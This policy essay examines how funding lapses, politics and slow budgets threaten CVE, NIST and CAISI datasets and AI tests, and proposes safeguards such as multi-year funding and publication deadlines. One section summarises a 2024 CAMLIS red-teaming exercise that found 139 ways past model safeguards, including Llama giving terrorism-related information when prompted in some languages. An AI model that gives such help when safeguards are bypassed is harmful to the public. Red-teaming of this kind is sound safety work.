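The CVE list came close to a worse failure on 15 April 2025, when MITRE confirmed that its government funding for the list would lapse the next day. Security companies and intelligence agencies had used the list as a common reference for 25 years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CISA extended the contract that night. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) reports that the $57.8 million agreement had always included an option to continue until March 2026, so CISA could have prevented the alarm by using the option a few weeks earlier.

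Members of the CVE board responded by launching a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to keep the programme stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). The immediate danger has since passed. An article on longform.social (2026) reported that the board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond then.

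The list never stopped, so the direct harm was small. But companies around the world had built their products on a list that depended on one agency renewing one contract. A shared AI test would be easier to replace, because developers could switch to another. An archive of AI incidents would be harder to replace, because a gap of several months might be impossible to fill.

### Tests that age faster than budgets

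An AI test may stay difficult for only about a year, as UK AISI's cyber ranges did, whereas a software flaw from 2019 still needs an accurate description.

Governments work more slowly. NIST took 22 months to replace a contractor after learning that it had to. The DualChem chemistry test took 20 months to appear. Budgets are slower still, because US agencies send the White House their requests about a year before the money becomes available. An agency that discovered in December 2026 that its test had become too easy would probably have missed the budget round for the year starting in October 2027. It would have to wait until October 2028 for new money or take it from something else.

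The agency therefore has to start building a replacement before it knows it needs one. If a test takes 20 months to build and stays useful for 12, the agency must begin a new one every year and will always have one or two under construction. At $2 million per test, covering a single subject would use a fifth of CAISSI's $10 million budget.

Writing spare questions in advance helps only with leaks. If models have become better at chemistry, they will answer the spare questions as easily as the old ones. The agency should instead include many questions that no current model can answer, so that the test can still measure later models. These questions cost more to write and check, and the agency will learn little from them in the first year, because every model will fail them.

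### The red-teaming report that never appeared

Officials can also make a dataset less useful by withholding part of it. In October 2024 about 40 people spent two days attacking AI systems at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with an undisclosed US government partner, according to Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom are from that organisation. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* identifies the exercise as part of NIST's ARIA programme.

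The organisers picked the attackers from the top scorers in ARIA's online contest and divided them into two teams. The targets included Meta's Llama model, a security product and a tool that generates video avatars. Participants also had to judge whether NIST's AI 600-1, a list of generative AI risks, was a useful guide for red teaming.

Testers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED investigation. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Some of NIST's risk categories turned out to be too vague to use. The count alone doesn't show how weak the systems were, because it counts methods and the summary doesn't give the number of attempts. But a developer could have used the methods to repair its models, and NIST could have used the criticism to improve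 its categories.

The organisers finished a report, but the government never published it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

The evidence for a political motive is therefore anonymous testimony from more than one person, and it doesn't describe an order from the new administration. If the account is right, officials serving under President Biden began withholding the report because of what their successors might think. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under Biden too. One participant suspected that the report was withheld because of hostility to work on diversity. Another theory is that the government became more interested in weapons than in everyday harms.

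The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for much the same kind of red-teaming that the CAMLIS participants had done, though the government had still not released the results of their work.

### What changes when the government changes

Under the Action Plan, NIST is also to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use to organise their safety work. An elected government is entitled to change official guidance, but the change also affects datasets, because people label data with the categories in such guides. If an agency deletes the category "misinformation" from a red-team corpus, researchers can no longer easily find those conversations or compare this year's models with last year's.

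The mission of the testing centre has changed in a similar way. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre now looks for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models, works to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and helps secure US "dominance" of international standards. That last duty will make it harder for the centre to persuade other countries that its tests are neutral, even if every question is fair.

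Its choice of models adds to the difficulty. Since the June 2025 name change, all the assessments of named models on NIST's list of the centre's publications have been of Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. Readers who see reports only on Chinese models' weaknesses may assume that American models don't share them.

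The individual results seem credible. CAISI ran American models on the same tests for comparison, some of the benchmarks were public, and its partner on Kimi K3, UK AISI, has no duty to promote American standards. The focus on China has a practical explanation, since many Chinese models are open-weight, whereas American companies usually provide access under voluntary agreements. But the selection of models is still a poor guide to where the risks are.

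That selection may not be the centre's own choice. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says that in June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. After the reported order, the centre still released assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, its practices for AI incidents, and a draft guide to uplift studies. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, therefore overstates the change when it says that by November the centre had "stopped publishing its research". Members of Congress have asked why the centre's other reports stopped.

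The reported order makes more sense as protection for intelligence or for companies than for the public, although nobody outside the government knows the reasons for it. A detailed account of a powerful new model's hacking skills might help criminals, which can justify secrecy, but the same argument applies more strongly to a Chinese model that criminals can download and modify.

### Who runs the testing centre?

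When the centre took the name CAISI in 2025, NIST said it would stay within the agency. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. ABC News, citing two former officials, describes the arrangement as informal.

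The centre was in a weak position to resist. It got a director in April 2026, but he left within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who worries about politics in the centre, wants nonpartisan experts in charge. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a larger budget would pay for better tests. But outsiders will trust the results of a secret test only if they believe nobody had a reason to change them.

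### Large duties and small budgets

The Action Plan contains the closest thing to a federal mandate for AI test data. Under the plan, CAISI should work with security agencies and research institutions to build, maintain and update tests of national-security risks. NIST should publish guidance to help other agencies run their own evaluations, and the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation should invest in places to test AI. The plan sets policy but provides no money, and it doesn't require anyone to share the tests.

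In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, compared with the "up to $10 million" that Congress appropriated for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also tried to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but then left it in place.

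ABC News reports that UK AISI's budget is about eight times the American centre's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. The bill would bring the centre to about a quarter of the British level, while Obernolte's amendment would have taken it slightly above that level. Even the smaller sum is uncertain, because the bill only authorises spending and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

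The committee approved several related bills the same day. One would require NIST to set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, which could become an AI equivalent of the NVD. NIST would be running a second catalogue while still behind on the NVD, so Congress ought to fund the analysts as well as the launch. Another bill would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers and students computing power, data and tools. It might be a suitable place to keep harmless test sets. A third concerns federal data for training AI models rather than testing them.

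In September 2026, the White House made its main commitment of the year, a voluntary safety pact with leading AI companies. The pact relies on what President Trump called "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

### What would protect a dataset, and at what price?

Longer funding is the most obvious protection. Congress can appropriate money that an agency may spend over several years, so the agency could sign contracts for the next test before the current one stops being useful. But Congress would have less control over a badly run programme. With five years of guaranteed money, the NVD's managers might have been even slower to write a plan. To limit this risk, Congress could release each year's share only after the agency published its backlog, the age of its tests and the date of the next replacement.

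Several funders can also share the cost, but this makes a partial loss of funding more likely. A dataset with one funder that has a 10% chance of leaving each year has the same chance of losing all its funding. With two equal funders who each have that chance and decide independently, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. NVD enrichment stopped in the same period that NVD lost half its money, although the contract lapse also contributed. With four equal funders, the chance of losing at least half is about 5%, but the agency has to satisfy four sets of reporting rules and still needs a cash reserve and a cheaper plan for a bad year.

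A non-profit or university host is somewhat insulated from politics, as the University of Pennsylvania is for language data. It can hire people faster than a government office, and a new minister can't simply reassign its staff. But the CVE list, which the non-profit MITRE runs, nearly lost its funding because all the money came through one agency. A host needs its own income or a contract that requires the sponsor to give long notice before leaving. If it makes up a shortfall with donations from AI developers, it faces commercial pressure instead of political pressure. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would face the same choice.

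Publication rules cost little and would have made the biggest difference to the CAMLIS report. An agency could list every test in a public register before testing begins, then publish the results within 90 days unless a named official gives a written reason for delay, such as a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed yet. The contract could also let an outside partner publish if the agency missed the deadline. Cautious officials were able to keep the CAMLIS report secret by doing nothing, but these rules would have required them to explain why.

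These rules need to work automatically, because a right to request information is slow and expensive to use if an agency resists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary AI testing framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. But with automatic publication, some companies would stay away from voluntary tests because they couldn't block a bad result. An agency might offer them time to repair their models before the report appears, without letting them block it.

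Versioning protects a dataset from becoming outdated and from political interference. If each release is numbered and stays available, a category that a new government drops from version 3 remains in version 2. Researchers can still compare models on the questions both versions share. Universities or foreign agencies could hold copies of the harmless material so that no single office could withdraw it. However, someone has to keep the old software working, and users need a clear warning when an old version contains errors.

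The agency should also decide in advance when to retire a test, for instance once three developers' models score above 90% or a check shows that the questions have leaked. Otherwise officials may keep a flattering test too long or drop an embarrassing one too early. The rule should also require work on the replacement to start well before the old test is due to retire. When a test takes 20 months to build, starting once scores reach 90% is far too late, and even starting at 50% may be too late.
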